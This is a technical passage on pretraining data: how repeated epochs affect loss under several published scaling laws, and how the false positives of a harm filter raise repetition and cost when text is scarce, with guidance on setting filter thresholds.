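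Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems made up only about 1% of the training data but had a large effect on how the model tended to act. But the experiment did not test whether synthetic text can replace trillions of tokens of human knowledge. A developer who refills a filtered corpus with synthetic text also has to run the harm filter on the new text, since the model that wrote it may have learned from the documents the filter was meant to remove.

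## What a repeated token is worth

A developer who has run out of good text can fill the token budget by training on the same text again. Repeated text usually helps less than new text, so researchers calculate a run's effective data, the amount of new text that would give the same loss as the run's mix of new and repeated text.

### The four-epoch rule

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues made the first attempt to measure the value of repeated text. They trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and almost 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. The text came from C4, and each run repeated its whole training set, shuffled after every epoch.

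In one set of runs, models of equal size had the same token budget but different amounts of unique text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

To describe all the runs, they replaced the token count D in the Chinchilla scaling law with effective data:

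effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−(R − 1)/R*))

U and R again stand for unique tokens and epochs, and R* is a constant of about 15, fitted to the runs. With few repeats, the formula gives almost U × R, so repeated text counts nearly in full. With many repeats, it levels off at U × (1 + R*), so no amount of repetition makes a corpus worth more than about 16 times its size.

| Epochs | Effective data, in multiples of U | Average value of a repeated token |
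|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 6.59 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.36 |

This work gives two rules of thumb. Repeated text is nearly as good as fresh text up to about four epochs, and returns fall sharply beyond about 16. Going from 16 epochs to 40 adds 24 passes but only about 4.4 passes' worth of effective data.

The formula has a serious gap because it doesn't account for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and becomes worse at predicting anything else. Effective data never falls as epochs increase, so the predicted loss never rises. Real models can overfit, as some of Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs did, including models trained for 44 epochs, and the formula put their loss far too low.

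### Value and cost

Chai and Xiong compare each repeated run with two others of the same model size. The first is a single pass over the same unique tokens, and comparing against it shows whether a developer with no more text should keep training. The second is a single pass over as many fresh tokens as the repeated run processed in total, and comparing against it shows how much worse repeated tokens are than fresh ones.

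The first comparison gives the value of a repeated token, η. Chai and Xiong find the number of fresh tokens, U_eq, that would have given the repeated run's loss in a single pass, and then calculate

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

η is 1 if repeated tokens are as good as fresh ones and 0 if they add nothing. A model with 59 million parameters was trained for two passes over 25 billion tokens and reached the loss that 46.2 billion fresh tokens would have given. The second pass added the equivalent of 21.2 billion fresh tokens, so η was 21.2/25, or 0.85. With this much data, the loss hardly changes as tokens are added, so an error of 0.002 bits per byte in the measured loss could put η anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

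The paper's main experiment covered five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, budgets of 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and up to 16 epochs. The models trained on the Common Crawl part of a cleaned public corpus. At every budget, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. After eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 of a fresh token at 300 tokens per parameter, but nothing at 5.

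They call the number of epochs at which η falls to one half the critical epoch count:

critical epoch count ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D/N is the token budget, including repeats, per parameter. In the measurements, η fell to one half after four to five epochs for budgets of up to 20 tokens per parameter and after about ten epochs at 300, and model size made little difference. Because η is an average over all the repeats, a token in the last of those epochs is worth less than half as much as a fresh one.

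The second comparison gives the excess loss, the gap between the repeated run and an equally long run on fresh text. It follows

excess loss = A × z^p, where z = (R − 1) × N_total / U

N_total is the number of parameters, including the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers). The fitted constants are A = 0.0203 bits per byte (not the same A as in the Chinchilla law) and p = 1.07. So z rises with the number of repeats and falls as unique text per parameter grows.

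At a fixed token budget, more epochs also mean less unique text, so excess loss rises quickly. With 20 tokens per parameter, embeddings included, the formula gives an excess loss of 0.002 bits per byte for two epochs, 0.012 for four, 0.06 for eight and 0.29 for sixteen. The total loss of such models is around one bit per byte, so four epochs add about 1% and sixteen add nearly 30%.

### Larger models on the same text

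Earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models suffer more from repetition. Chai and Xiong attribute much of the disagreement to differences in what each study held fixed as its models grew.

| Held fixed | Model sizes | Result on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion unique tokens | 127 million to 2 billion | Best number of epochs falls from 15.3 to 3.6 |
| 2.5 unique tokens per parameter | 23 million to 1.2 billion | Best number of epochs stays between 3.7 and 4.4 |
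| Budget of 20 tokens per parameter, half of it from text seen eight times | 45 million to 1.2 billion | Excess loss falls from 0.032 to 0.022 bits per byte |

The best epoch count falls from 15 to about 4 because the corpus stays the same while the model grows, which raises z. In the first experiment, the best count was roughly 4.5 × (U/N)^0.51, where U/N is the number of unique tokens per parameter. The largest model had half a unique token per parameter, far less than any commercial developer would use. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, repeats included. A developer who enlarges the model and the corpus together has little reason to cut the number of epochs.

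The best epoch count also differs from the critical one. It is the point after which more training on the same text makes the model worse, regardless of how much compute it uses. The three smallest models in the first experiment had not clearly reached that point after 64 epochs.

### Overfitting as a separate cost

Four months before Chai and Xiong, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, had proposed a similar cost term. They count every repeated token as fresh in the Chinchilla law and then add a penalty for overfitting:

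L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × R)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

They fitted the constants to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on FineWeb for up to 16 epochs. With P = 0.023, the formula explained 95% of the variation in loss among the runs that repeated text. Muennighoff and colleagues' effective-data formula explained only 58%, even after refitting lowered its R* from about 15 to 7.75.

A version with more constants changes the penalty to

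P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

and explains 99% of the variation. The fitted values are δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64, with a new value for P. Because δ is greater than 1, each additional epoch does more damage than the one before.

This changes how a developer with a fixed corpus should use extra computing power. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended putting most of it into more epochs, whereas Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues tested both recommendations with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. The older formula selected a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. The new formula selected one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs, which reached 17.7.

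Lovelace and colleagues trace the older advice to the constants behind it. Muennighoff and colleagues took their basic Chinchilla constants from DeepMind's runs, and those constants explained only 71% of the variation among their own single-epoch models. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to the right runs, the older formula also favoured larger models.

### Does more text per parameter help?

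Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, keep the idea of effective data but let its ceiling vary. For repeated text, their formula for the average value of a repeated token is

η = (R*/r) × (1 − exp(−r/R*)), where r = R − 1

This is Muennighoff and colleagues' curve in another form, except that R* now depends on the model and the corpus:

R* = K × (U/N)^ρ × N^σ

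Their fit to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters gives ρ = −0.42, σ = −0.41 and ln K = 10.93. Both exponents are negative, so repetition helps less when the model is larger and when it has more unique text per parameter. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, R* is about 8 for a model with 100 million parameters and 4 for one with 600 million. Extrapolating to 8 billion parameters gives an R* of about 1.4, which would mean that repetition could never make the corpus worth more than 2.4 times its size. Qin and colleagues conclude that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and that larger models should use fewer epochs.

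Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend. In their runs, repeated tokens were worth more when there were more tokens per parameter. The two teams define this ratio differently, since Qin and colleagues count only unique tokens, but that can't explain the conflict because the two ratios rise and fall together at any given number of epochs.

Chai and Xiong blame Qin and colleagues' method, which works backwards from a fitted formula to the value of a repeated token. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the fit becomes a large error in the value. When Chai and Xiong applied this method to their own runs, they found no consistent trend. They saw the rise when they instead read the values off the measured losses of single-epoch runs.

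They also object that an effective-data formula cannot describe a run that ends up worse than a single pass over its text, because effective data never drops below U. Of the 80 repeated runs they could check against a single pass, 21 ended up worse. Over the whole experiment, the effective-data formula's predictions differed from the measured loss by about 13% on average, compared with 3% for a formula with an added penalty like Lovelace and colleagues'.

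These are good reasons to doubt the fitted values, but the training recipes also differed. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, a setting that limits overfitting, while Chai and Xiong used none. Overfitting is worst when a model has little text per parameter, so weight decay should help most there. That could raise the value of repeated tokens at the low end enough to flatten or reverse the trend, so each team may be right about its own recipe. The obvious test would be to tune weight decay and read the values off measured losses, but neither paper does both.

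The disagreement grows with model size. For a budget of 300 tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong's formula gives a critical epoch count of about ten for any model. Qin and colleagues' formula gives about six for a model with 361 million parameters and about two for one with 8 billion. Both teams' experiments covered the smaller size, but neither team tested the larger one.

### Weight decay and ensembles

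Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise text. Developers usually set it to 0.1. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. The best setting for their larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. At the usual setting, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With tuned weight decay, loss kept falling as models grew, and the best number of epochs was 16 for the two smaller sizes and 8 for the two larger ones.

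Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their penalty, P, by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. It also raised the loss of models that saw each token only once, so it helps only when a run repeats its text enough. With 250 million unique tokens, by their formula, the break-even point was about 3 × 10^18 operations, where the best run repeated its text about six times. At three times that computation, the best run with strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the best run at the usual setting.

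Hiding random tokens in the input brings a further gain. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on each text twice per step, once intact and once with some tokens masked. Most of the improvement came from strong weight decay, which lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. On top of this, masking lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. The researchers estimate that masking is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, though it requires more computation per step.

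Developers can also train several models on the same text from different random starting points and average their predictions, which is called ensembling. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the loss of a single tuned model would level off at 3.43 as the model grew. The loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would level off at 3.34 as members were added, or at 3.27 if each member was allowed to overfit a little more. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of larger models and larger ensembles. An ensemble of eight takes eight times as much computation to run as one member, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate such an ensemble kept 83% of the improvement.

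In Lovelace and colleagues' formula, the lowest possible loss on a small corpus starts to rise once compute exceeds a modest amount. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to fixed weight decay and the absence of ensembles. To fix it, Baron and colleagues tuned weight decay and added a term to the formula that lowers the loss as the ensemble gains members. They found that the best weight decay grows with model size (N) and epochs (R) and shrinks with unique text (U), roughly as N^0.40 × R^0.66 / U^0.87. On 100 million tokens, their recipe brought the loss below 3.20, while the earlier recipe got no lower than 3.35.

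Few commercial training runs have so little text that ensembles are the best use of their computing power. By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, a second ensemble member becomes worthwhile at about 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 operations. For U = 100 million tokens, that is roughly 7,000 times the computation of one pass over the data with a model of the size the Chinchilla rule suggests.

### Which text to repeat, and in what order

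Two runs with the same model, unique text and number of epochs can end with quite different losses. Chai and Xiong split a corpus into pieces and compared repeating the whole corpus with repeating each piece several times in a row. Repeating pieces in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, while changing the order of the pieces within each epoch changed it by less than 0.01.

Developers often repeat only part of the text. In the experiments, this increased loss by about a quarter as much as the formula for whole-corpus repetition predicts. If a fraction f of the budget comes from a repeated subset, and z_sub is z calculated for that subset alone, the excess loss is proportional to f^1.63 × z_sub^0.53. Filling half the budget with text seen twice increased loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte at any model size. Repeating many documents once is slightly better than repeating fewer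 documents several times.

The type of text matters more. In a small model trained for 16 epochs on 200 million tokens, loss on code ended 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while loss on books had not risen. Repetition generally did harm faster in sources with a more predictable mix of tokens.

Changing the text slightly between passes can help. Chai and Xiong split the same words into different tokens on each pass, which made results worse at four epochs or fewer but lowered the loss by 0.15 bits per byte at sixteen. Qin and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the documents. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, paraphrases were worth more than plain repeats for models below about 50 million parameters and less for models above about 190 million.

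### From small models to large ones

Apart from Muennighoff and colleagues' largest models, almost all of this evidence comes from models with at most 2 billion parameters, often trained on less text than a large developer processes in a few minutes. Their 8.7-billion-parameter run, in which four epochs raised the loss by 0.5%, provides a rough check on each formula's prediction.

| Formula | Predicted rise in loss |
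|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, R* = 15 | 0.3% |
| Lovelace and colleagues, simple penalty | 0.6% |
| Chai and Xiong | 1.4% |
| Lovelace and colleagues, penalty with more constants | 1.6% |
| Qin and colleagues | 1.7% |

These predictions take the loss on fresh text from a Chinchilla law that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, and they assume four bytes per token. The first formula has an advantage because its constant comes from the same set of experiments. The other four come from much smaller models trained on different text, and three of them overstate the loss added by repetition about threefold. Lovelace and colleagues' more flexible penalty fits small models better than their simple one but does worse here. One run isn't enough to determine which formula is best, but it suggests treating the higher estimates as cautious.

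Chai and Xiong fitted their formula for the critical epoch count to runs with at most 300 tokens per parameter. Current training budgets can be much larger, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. The formula gives about 16 epochs at that budget, but this extrapolates far beyond the runs used to fit it.

These formulas all predict loss on held-out text, but developers care about what a model can do. Loss and ability seem to be correlated. Qin and colleagues found that models with the same loss had similar benchmark scores whether they had trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating data for up to four epochs made no difference on benchmarks. But a small rise in average loss could still hide a larger drop in ability in one subject, especially if the developer repeats text on that subject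 more than the rest.

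## How removed text becomes extra epochs and higher loss

A filter that removes a share s of a corpus leaves U(1 − s) unique tokens. If that still covers the token budget D, the filter adds no repetition, because the developer fills the gap with text that the run would otherwise have left unused. If it doesn't, the developer has to repeat text, and the average number of epochs becomes

R′ = D / (U(1 − s)) = R / (1 − s)

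where R = D/U is the number of epochs without the filter.

Text starts to repeat when the share removed, s, exceeds 1 − D/U, the share of the corpus that the developer didn't need for training. Li and colleagues trained on about 2.6 trillion of their 4.1 trillion tokens, so a filter could have removed 37% before any text had to repeat. A developer with 10 trillion tokens and a training budget of 9.5 trillion can remove only 5% without repetition, and removing 10% means training for 1.06 epochs. If the developer already trains on the whole corpus, removing 10% raises one epoch to 1.11, four to 4.4 and ten to 11.1.

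The run processes the same number of tokens with or without the filter, so the effect on loss depends on how much less the model learns from the extra repeats than it would have learned from the removed text. Neither Muennighoff and colleagues nor Chai and Xiong applied their formulas to harm filters, so the increases in loss given here are calculated from those formulas, not measured.

### How much effective data a filter removes

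Filtering out a fraction s of a corpus reduces its unique tokens from U to U(1 − s), and a run with the same token budget then takes 1/(1 − s) times as many epochs. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' effective-data formula, with their fitted constant of 15.39, three epochs over the unfiltered corpus are equivalent to 2.876U of fresh text. After a filter removes 10%, the run takes 3.33 epochs over the remaining text, which is equivalent to 0.9 × 3.165U = 2.849U. Removing 10% of the text therefore reduces the effective data by only 0.9%.

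| Share removed | Effective data lost at 3 epochs | Effective data lost at 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| 30% | 3.6% | 11.3% |

Removing text raises loss only slightly at three epochs because a few more repeats are almost as good as the text they replace. At ten epochs, another repeat helps much less.

### How much a filter raises the excess loss

Chai and Xiong's excess loss depends on z, the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter. A filter raises z in two ways, since it increases the number of epochs and also leaves less unique text for each parameter. After filtering,

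z′ = (R − 1 + s) / (1 − s)² × N_total/U

and for a small s the increase is about

s × (2R − 1) × N_total/U

With the same corpus and model, the same filter therefore raises z seven times as much in a four-epoch run as in a one-epoch run, and 19 times as much in a ten-epoch run.

Suppose one of their models, with 185 million parameters (236 million with embeddings), trains for four epochs on 3.7 billion unique tokens, about 20 per parameter. This setup is within the range of their experiments. Then z is 3 × 0.236/3.7 = 0.19, and the excess loss is 0.0035 bits per byte. If a filter removes 10% of the corpus, the run takes 4.44 epochs over the remaining 3.33 billion tokens. That raises z to 0.24 and the excess loss to 0.0045, so the filter adds 0.0010 bits per byte.

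In a one-epoch run on the same corpus, the filter would add 0.0001 bits per byte. At four epochs it adds about nine times as much, rather than seven, because excess loss rises slightly faster than z. If the run instead reaches four epochs by keeping the token budget at 3.7 billion and shrinking the corpus to a quarter of its size, the filter adds 0.0045 bits per byte, about 40 times the one-epoch increase.

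For comparison, the models in these experiments have a total loss of around one bit per byte. Chai and Xiong treat differences below 0.002 as too small to measure. When they trained one configuration with three random seeds, the measured increase in loss from a second epoch ranged from 0.0003 to 0.003.

### Why the two formulas disagree

Muennighoff and colleagues also give a formula that turns effective data into loss:

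L = 1.87 + 521 / N^0.353 + 1488 / (effective data)^0.353

At four bytes per token, this formula gives an increase of 0.0007 bits per byte for the 10% filter in the worked example, not far from the 0.0010 above. With a quarter of the text and the same number of epochs, the two estimates differ more, at 0.0011 and 0.0045.

The share of effective data that a filter removes depends only on s and R, so it doesn't change with model size. In Chai and Xiong's formula, the penalty grows with the number of parameters per unique token. The full 2023 law comes closer to that formula because it also discounts parameters that the corpus is too small to support, which raises its estimate for the smaller corpus from 0.0011 to more than 0.004.

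The two laws still give different estimates when a model is very large for its corpus. Galactica, a language model trained mostly on scientific text, had 120 billion parameters and took 4.25 passes over 106 billion unique tokens. Removing 10% of that corpus would raise loss by about 0.0015 bits per byte under the full 2023 law and 0.024 under Chai and Xiong's formula. Chai and Xiong's figure is probably too high. Galactica is more than 300 times the size of any model they used to fit the formula, and the formula had already overstated how much repetition raises loss about threefold for an 8.7-billion-parameter model. The 2023 law's figure may be too low, because that law leaves out overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues found that it underestimated loss more and more as they added repeats, especially for models that were large for their data.

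Many current models are trained on far more text per parameter. For 8 billion parameters, 4 trillion unique tokens and four epochs, the estimated increase in average loss from removing 10% of the text is below 0.0001 bits per byte under both approaches. This is also an extrapolation, but both approaches give a tiny effect.

### From false-positive rates to loss

When harmful text is rare, the removed share, s, is close to the false-positive rate, f. The table sets s = f, which leaves out the small effect of removing the harmful text itself. It uses the 185-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion unique tokens from the worked example. The epochs are those planned before filtering. The last three columns come from Chai and Xiong's formula and are in thousandths of a bit per byte.

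| False-positive rate | Effective data lost, 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 10 epochs | Added loss, 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1% | under 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.29% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.04% | 1.3% | 3.1% | 0.11 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 0.4% | 4.9% | 11.3% | 0.6 | 4.8 | 13.7 |

If the corpus has enough spare text, every entry becomes zero.

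Only three of the twelve loss figures exceed 2 thousandths, the smallest difference that Chai and Xiong consider measurable. Two are for a false-positive rate of 30%, and the third is for 10% at ten epochs. A false-positive rate of 1% barely raises the loss even at ten epochs, although at a prevalence of 0.1% such a filter removes ten benign tokens for each harmful one.

A developer who is short of text should therefore worry most about false-positive rates of several percent or more. At ten epochs, lowering the rate from 10% to 1% recovers about 3% of the effective data, and lowering it further to 0.1% recovers only about another 0.25%.

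### Setting the threshold when text is scarce

Lowering the threshold removes another slice of text. Suppose the slice has H harmful tokens and B benign ones, each harmful token does harm c, and each benign token is worth v to the model. Removing the slice prevents harm cH and costs vB, so the developer should remove it when

H/B > v/c

The left side is the odds that text in the slice is harmful. Setting k = c/v gives the earlier rule that removing one harmful token is worth losing up to k benign ones.

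The value of a benign token has two parts. The model can learn something from what the document says, and this is worth something however much other text there is. The token also saves the developer from repeating another one, which is worth something only when text is scarce. The 2023 formula gives a figure for the second part. If D stays fixed while U falls slightly, the effective tokens lost per benign token removed are

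1 + R* − (R* + R) × exp(−(R − 1)/R*)

This value is zero at one epoch, 0.09 at two, 0.43 at four and 2.2 at ten. It can exceed one because the model would have trained on the removed token several times.

In the invented score distribution used earlier, where 0.1% of the corpus is harmful, the effective tokens lost for each harmful token removed are roughly:

| Score of the slice | Benign tokens per harmful token | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 10 epochs |
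|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 90 | 8 | 39 | 200 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 2,248 | 210 | 980 | 5,000 |

Suppose the developer would give up to 100 effective tokens to keep one harmful token out of the corpus. At two or four epochs, the threshold should be 0.5, since removing the slice just below that would lose more than 100 effective tokens for each harmful token removed. At ten epochs, it should be 0.7. The scorer and the harm are the same, but the best threshold is higher because scarcer text makes each benign token worth more.

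With plenty of spare text, this disadvantage of filtering disappears, and the value of the lost content is the only reason not to set the threshold at 0.3 or lower. Chai and Xiong's formula makes the threshold more sensitive to scarcity. With a fixed token budget, going from four epochs to ten makes a benign token nearly 20 times as valuable by their formula, but about five times as valuable when measured in effective tokens.

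A developer has to set c by judging how much worse the model may become in exchange for keeping one dangerous document out of its training data, because no scaling law can determine it. Someone who thinks a single document could reveal a crucial step in making a weapon might put the figure in the millions of tokens, and the filter should then remove all of these slices at any number of epochs. The rule also treats every harmful token in a slice as equally harmful, although low-scoring text may contain less dangerous detail.

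### Repeated exposure to missed documents

Harmful documents that the filter misses are also repeated. With a fixed token budget, the model trains on each one R/(1 − s) times. Removing 10% of the corpus increases exposures per missed document by 11%, and removing 30% increases them by 43%.

The extra repetition of missed harmful text rarely outweighs better recall. In the ten-trillion-token example, an unfiltered four-epoch run processes 40 billion harmful tokens, counting repeats. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter misses 0.5 billion harmful tokens and the model trains on each 4.04 times, for a total of 2.0 billion. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter misses only 0.1 billion and the model trains on each 4.45 times, for a total of 0.44 billion. But if a filter removes 10% of benign text instead of 1% and catches no more harmful text, the total rises from 2.0 billion to 2.2 billion. So when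 text is scarce, false positives that don't improve recall make the model slightly less safe as well as less capable.

Repeated exposure also weakens the case for raising the threshold. Suppose the harm from a missed document grows in proportion to the number of times the model sees it. If keeping out a harmful token is worth 100 effective tokens at four epochs, it is worth 250 at ten. The developer should then still remove the 0.5 to 0.7 slice, which gives up about 200 effective tokens for each harmful token kept out. Under this assumption, the odds needed to justify removal would roughly double between four and ten epochs instead of rising fivefold.

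Harm may not grow in proportion to exposure. A model might need several exposures to learn a rare laboratory detail, or it might learn most of it from the first. Chai and Xiong measured loss on unseen text, not how much of a repeated document a model can reproduce, so their results can't show which is true.

### Near-domain text runs out first

Losses differ widely between subjects because false positives cluster in near-domain text, and the average doesn't show this. Suppose biology makes up 2% of a corpus that a developer plans to train on for four epochs, and a filter removes half of the biology and nothing else. This removes 1% of the corpus, so the average number of epochs rises only to 4.04, and the corpus loses 0.12% of its effective data.

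If the developer keeps biology at 2% of the training mix, however, the model now sees the remaining biology eight times. The 2023 formula, applied to biology alone, gives a loss of 11% of its effective data, about 90 times the loss for the whole corpus. With ten planned epochs, the model would see the remaining biology 20 times, and the loss would be 24%. These figures are rough because a model also learns some biology from other text. They also leave out facts that appeared only in the removed documents, which repetition cannot restore.

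A developer can instead let biology's share of the mix fall. The remaining papers then repeat about as often as other text, but the model gets only half as much biology training as planned. *DETER*, which had plenty of replacement text, found higher loss on biology but lower loss on general text, so a developer can't rely on general loss to detect a shortage of biology training.

Average loss is a poor warning because it tolerates heavy repetition of a small subset. In Chai and Xiong's experiments on web text, the number of times a subset could repeat before overall loss rose by 0.01 bits per byte was roughly

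2.7 / (subset's share of the token budget)^0.87

A subset that fills 10% of the budget could repeat about 20 times. A developer could repeat the surviving biology papers that often and see almost no change in average loss, even though the model learned little new from the later passes. The developer has to test the model on biology to find out how much biology knowledge it is missing.

### The best filter depends on the training budget

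*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect of scarcity in models that match images with captions. The team started with 128 million image-caption pairs and trained models on between 32 million and 640 million samples, including repeats. One filter, modelled on the one used for the public LAION dataset, kept the 10% of pairs whose captions best matched their images.

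After 128 million training samples, models trained on the filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher, averaged across 18 tasks, than models trained on the unfiltered data. Beyond about 450 million samples, models trained on the unfiltered data scored higher. By then, a model trained on the filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times.

With another scoring method, the best cutoff for recognising images moved steadily as training grew:

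| Samples processed | Best share to keep |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 million | Top 10% |
| 100 to 350 million | Top 20% |
| Over 350 million | Top 30% |

To explain this, Goyal and colleagues give each part of the data a starting value that falls by half after a certain number of repeats. The best tenth of the pairs started out the most valuable, but after four epochs, another pass over it was worth less than a first pass over the fourth-best tenth. They conclude that choosing a filter well requires knowing how long the model will train.

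The exact crossover points don't apply to language models. This kind of image model learns by comparing each pair with many others, so doubling the dataset quadruples the number of possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues note that the crossover could come much later with a larger dataset. Their filters also remove low-quality data, whereas a harm filter's false positives may be at least as useful as the text it keeps. That strengthens the case for keeping benign text when training is long, but loosening a harm filter to keep more of it also admits some harmful text.

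Evidence from language models is mixed. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and compares models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. The best share to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 arithmetic operations to 30% at 10^23. No run repeated its text, so scarcity can't explain the rise. The paper suggests that larger models can learn more from noisy but varied text. When model size stayed fixed and only the number of training tokens grew, the best share rose much more gradually.

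*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) tested cutoffs for a common type of quality classifier across several model sizes and training lengths, and found no clear trend after accounting for noise. It suggests that the other result relied too much on extrapolation. The two papers also rank documents differently, so both results could be right. For harm filters, the argument for a higher threshold at many epochs is more secure because it rests on the measured effect of repetition on loss, not on how noisy text affects large models.

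### Adding other text instead of repeating

A developer short of good text can lower the quality cutoff and train on new, lower-quality text instead of repeating the original text more times. Under the 2023 law, the last repeated token is worth 0.82 of a fresh one in a four-epoch run and 0.56 in a ten-epoch run. New text seen once is a better choice if it is worth more than that last repeat, so the developer can accept much worse text at ten epochs than at four.

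*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that models trained repeatedly on a small, carefully filtered set of German text stayed well ahead of models that kept seeing new text drawn at random. Training on varied text first and the filtered set later narrowed the gap but did not close it. Doubling the training of a one-billion-parameter model on the filtered set from 100 to 200 billion tokens raised its average score by 2.08 points, more than twice the gain for a 350-million-parameter model. But a developer replacing a harm filter's false positives would use better text than random web text, starting with the best text just below the quality cutoff.

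Repeating filtered data can also be worse than filtering less. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compares DCLM-baseline with a larger, more loosely filtered collection that contains it. When the model had fewer unique tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends, repeating DCLM-baseline could give worse results than a single pass over the larger collection.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports results from training models on Common Crawl text with no quality filter. Even after 100 billion tokens, the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign that it would ever do better when trained on this text than on the best filtered versions. With enough training, larger models did better on the unfiltered text than on some filtered versions, and this happened earlier as model size increased. The developer of a large model trained for many epochs may therefore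 lose little by admitting lower-quality web pages. This supports relaxing the quality filter before the harm filter, since most low-quality pages are useless rather than dangerous. The developer still has to run the harm filter on the added pages.

Code could also replace the removed text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens and replaced different shares of the ordinary text with Python code. Average scores on language tasks held steady until code made up half of the mix, and fell quickly beyond that. Scores on some tasks improved, including one that requires keeping track of changing facts. But code, like ordinary web pages, can fill the token budget without restoring the biology content that was removed.

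### Training on fewer tokens

The developer can also shorten the run instead of repeating text. If a filter removes 10% of the text and the number of epochs stays the same, the model processes 10% fewer tokens and loses 10% of its effective data. By the 2023 law, repeating the remaining text to fill the original token budget loses only 0.04% of the effective data if the developer planned one epoch, 1.3% for four and 3.1% for ten. Repeating is therefore the better choice in all three cases, although the shorter run needs 10% less computation.

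This changes when a run is close to the point where more repetition makes the model worse. In Chai and Xiong's experiments with a fixed corpus, the epoch count with the lowest loss grew roughly with the square root of the unique tokens per parameter. Removing 30% of the text lowers the best count by about 17%, while filling the original token budget with the remaining text raises the actual count by 43%. A developer who had planned to train to the best count would overshoot it by about 70% and should shorten the run.

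A developer can use the saved computation to train a larger model, which Lovelace and colleagues recommend over training for more epochs when the corpus is small. The larger model costs more to run after training, which matters for a developer with many users.

A small corpus eventually limits this option too. With the training recipe fixed, Chai and Xiong predict that a model with 164 million parameters reaches the lowest achievable loss on 500 million unique tokens, and one with 297 million parameters does so on a billion. Between those corpus sizes, a filter that removes 10% of the text lowers the largest useful model size by about 9%. Stronger weight decay or a filter that keeps more benign text would raise the limit.

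## Ways to keep more benign text at the same recall

Repeating or replacing text makes up for benign text that a filter has removed. To keep that text without losing recall, a developer needs either a better way to decide what to flag or a less drastic way to treat flagged text than deleting whole documents.

### Two filters in series

A developer can have a second filter check everything the first one flags, and remove a text only if both flag it. Let h₁ and f₁ be the first filter's recall and false-positive rate, and let h₂ and f₂ be the second filter's rates on the text that the first one flagged. Then

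combined recall = h₁ × h₂

combined false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

odds that removed text is harmful = π/(1 − π) × h₁/f₁ × h₂/f₂

The second filter can lower recall but not raise it, because it never examines the harmful text that the first one missed. The odds show whether keeping more benign text is worth the lost recall. If the second filter flags the same share of the harmful and the benign text it receives, h₂/f₂ is 1, and the filter does no better than releasing documents at random.

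The second filter's false-positive rate on all benign text does not reliably predict f₂. Suppose the first filter flags 10% of all benign text and the second would flag 1%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second also flags 1% of the benign text that reaches it, and the combined rate is 0.1%. But if both flag text because of the same virology terms, all of the second filter's mistakes may fall within the text that the first one flagged. Then f₂ is 10% and the combined rate is 1%, the same as using the second filter alone, so the first filter only saves computation.

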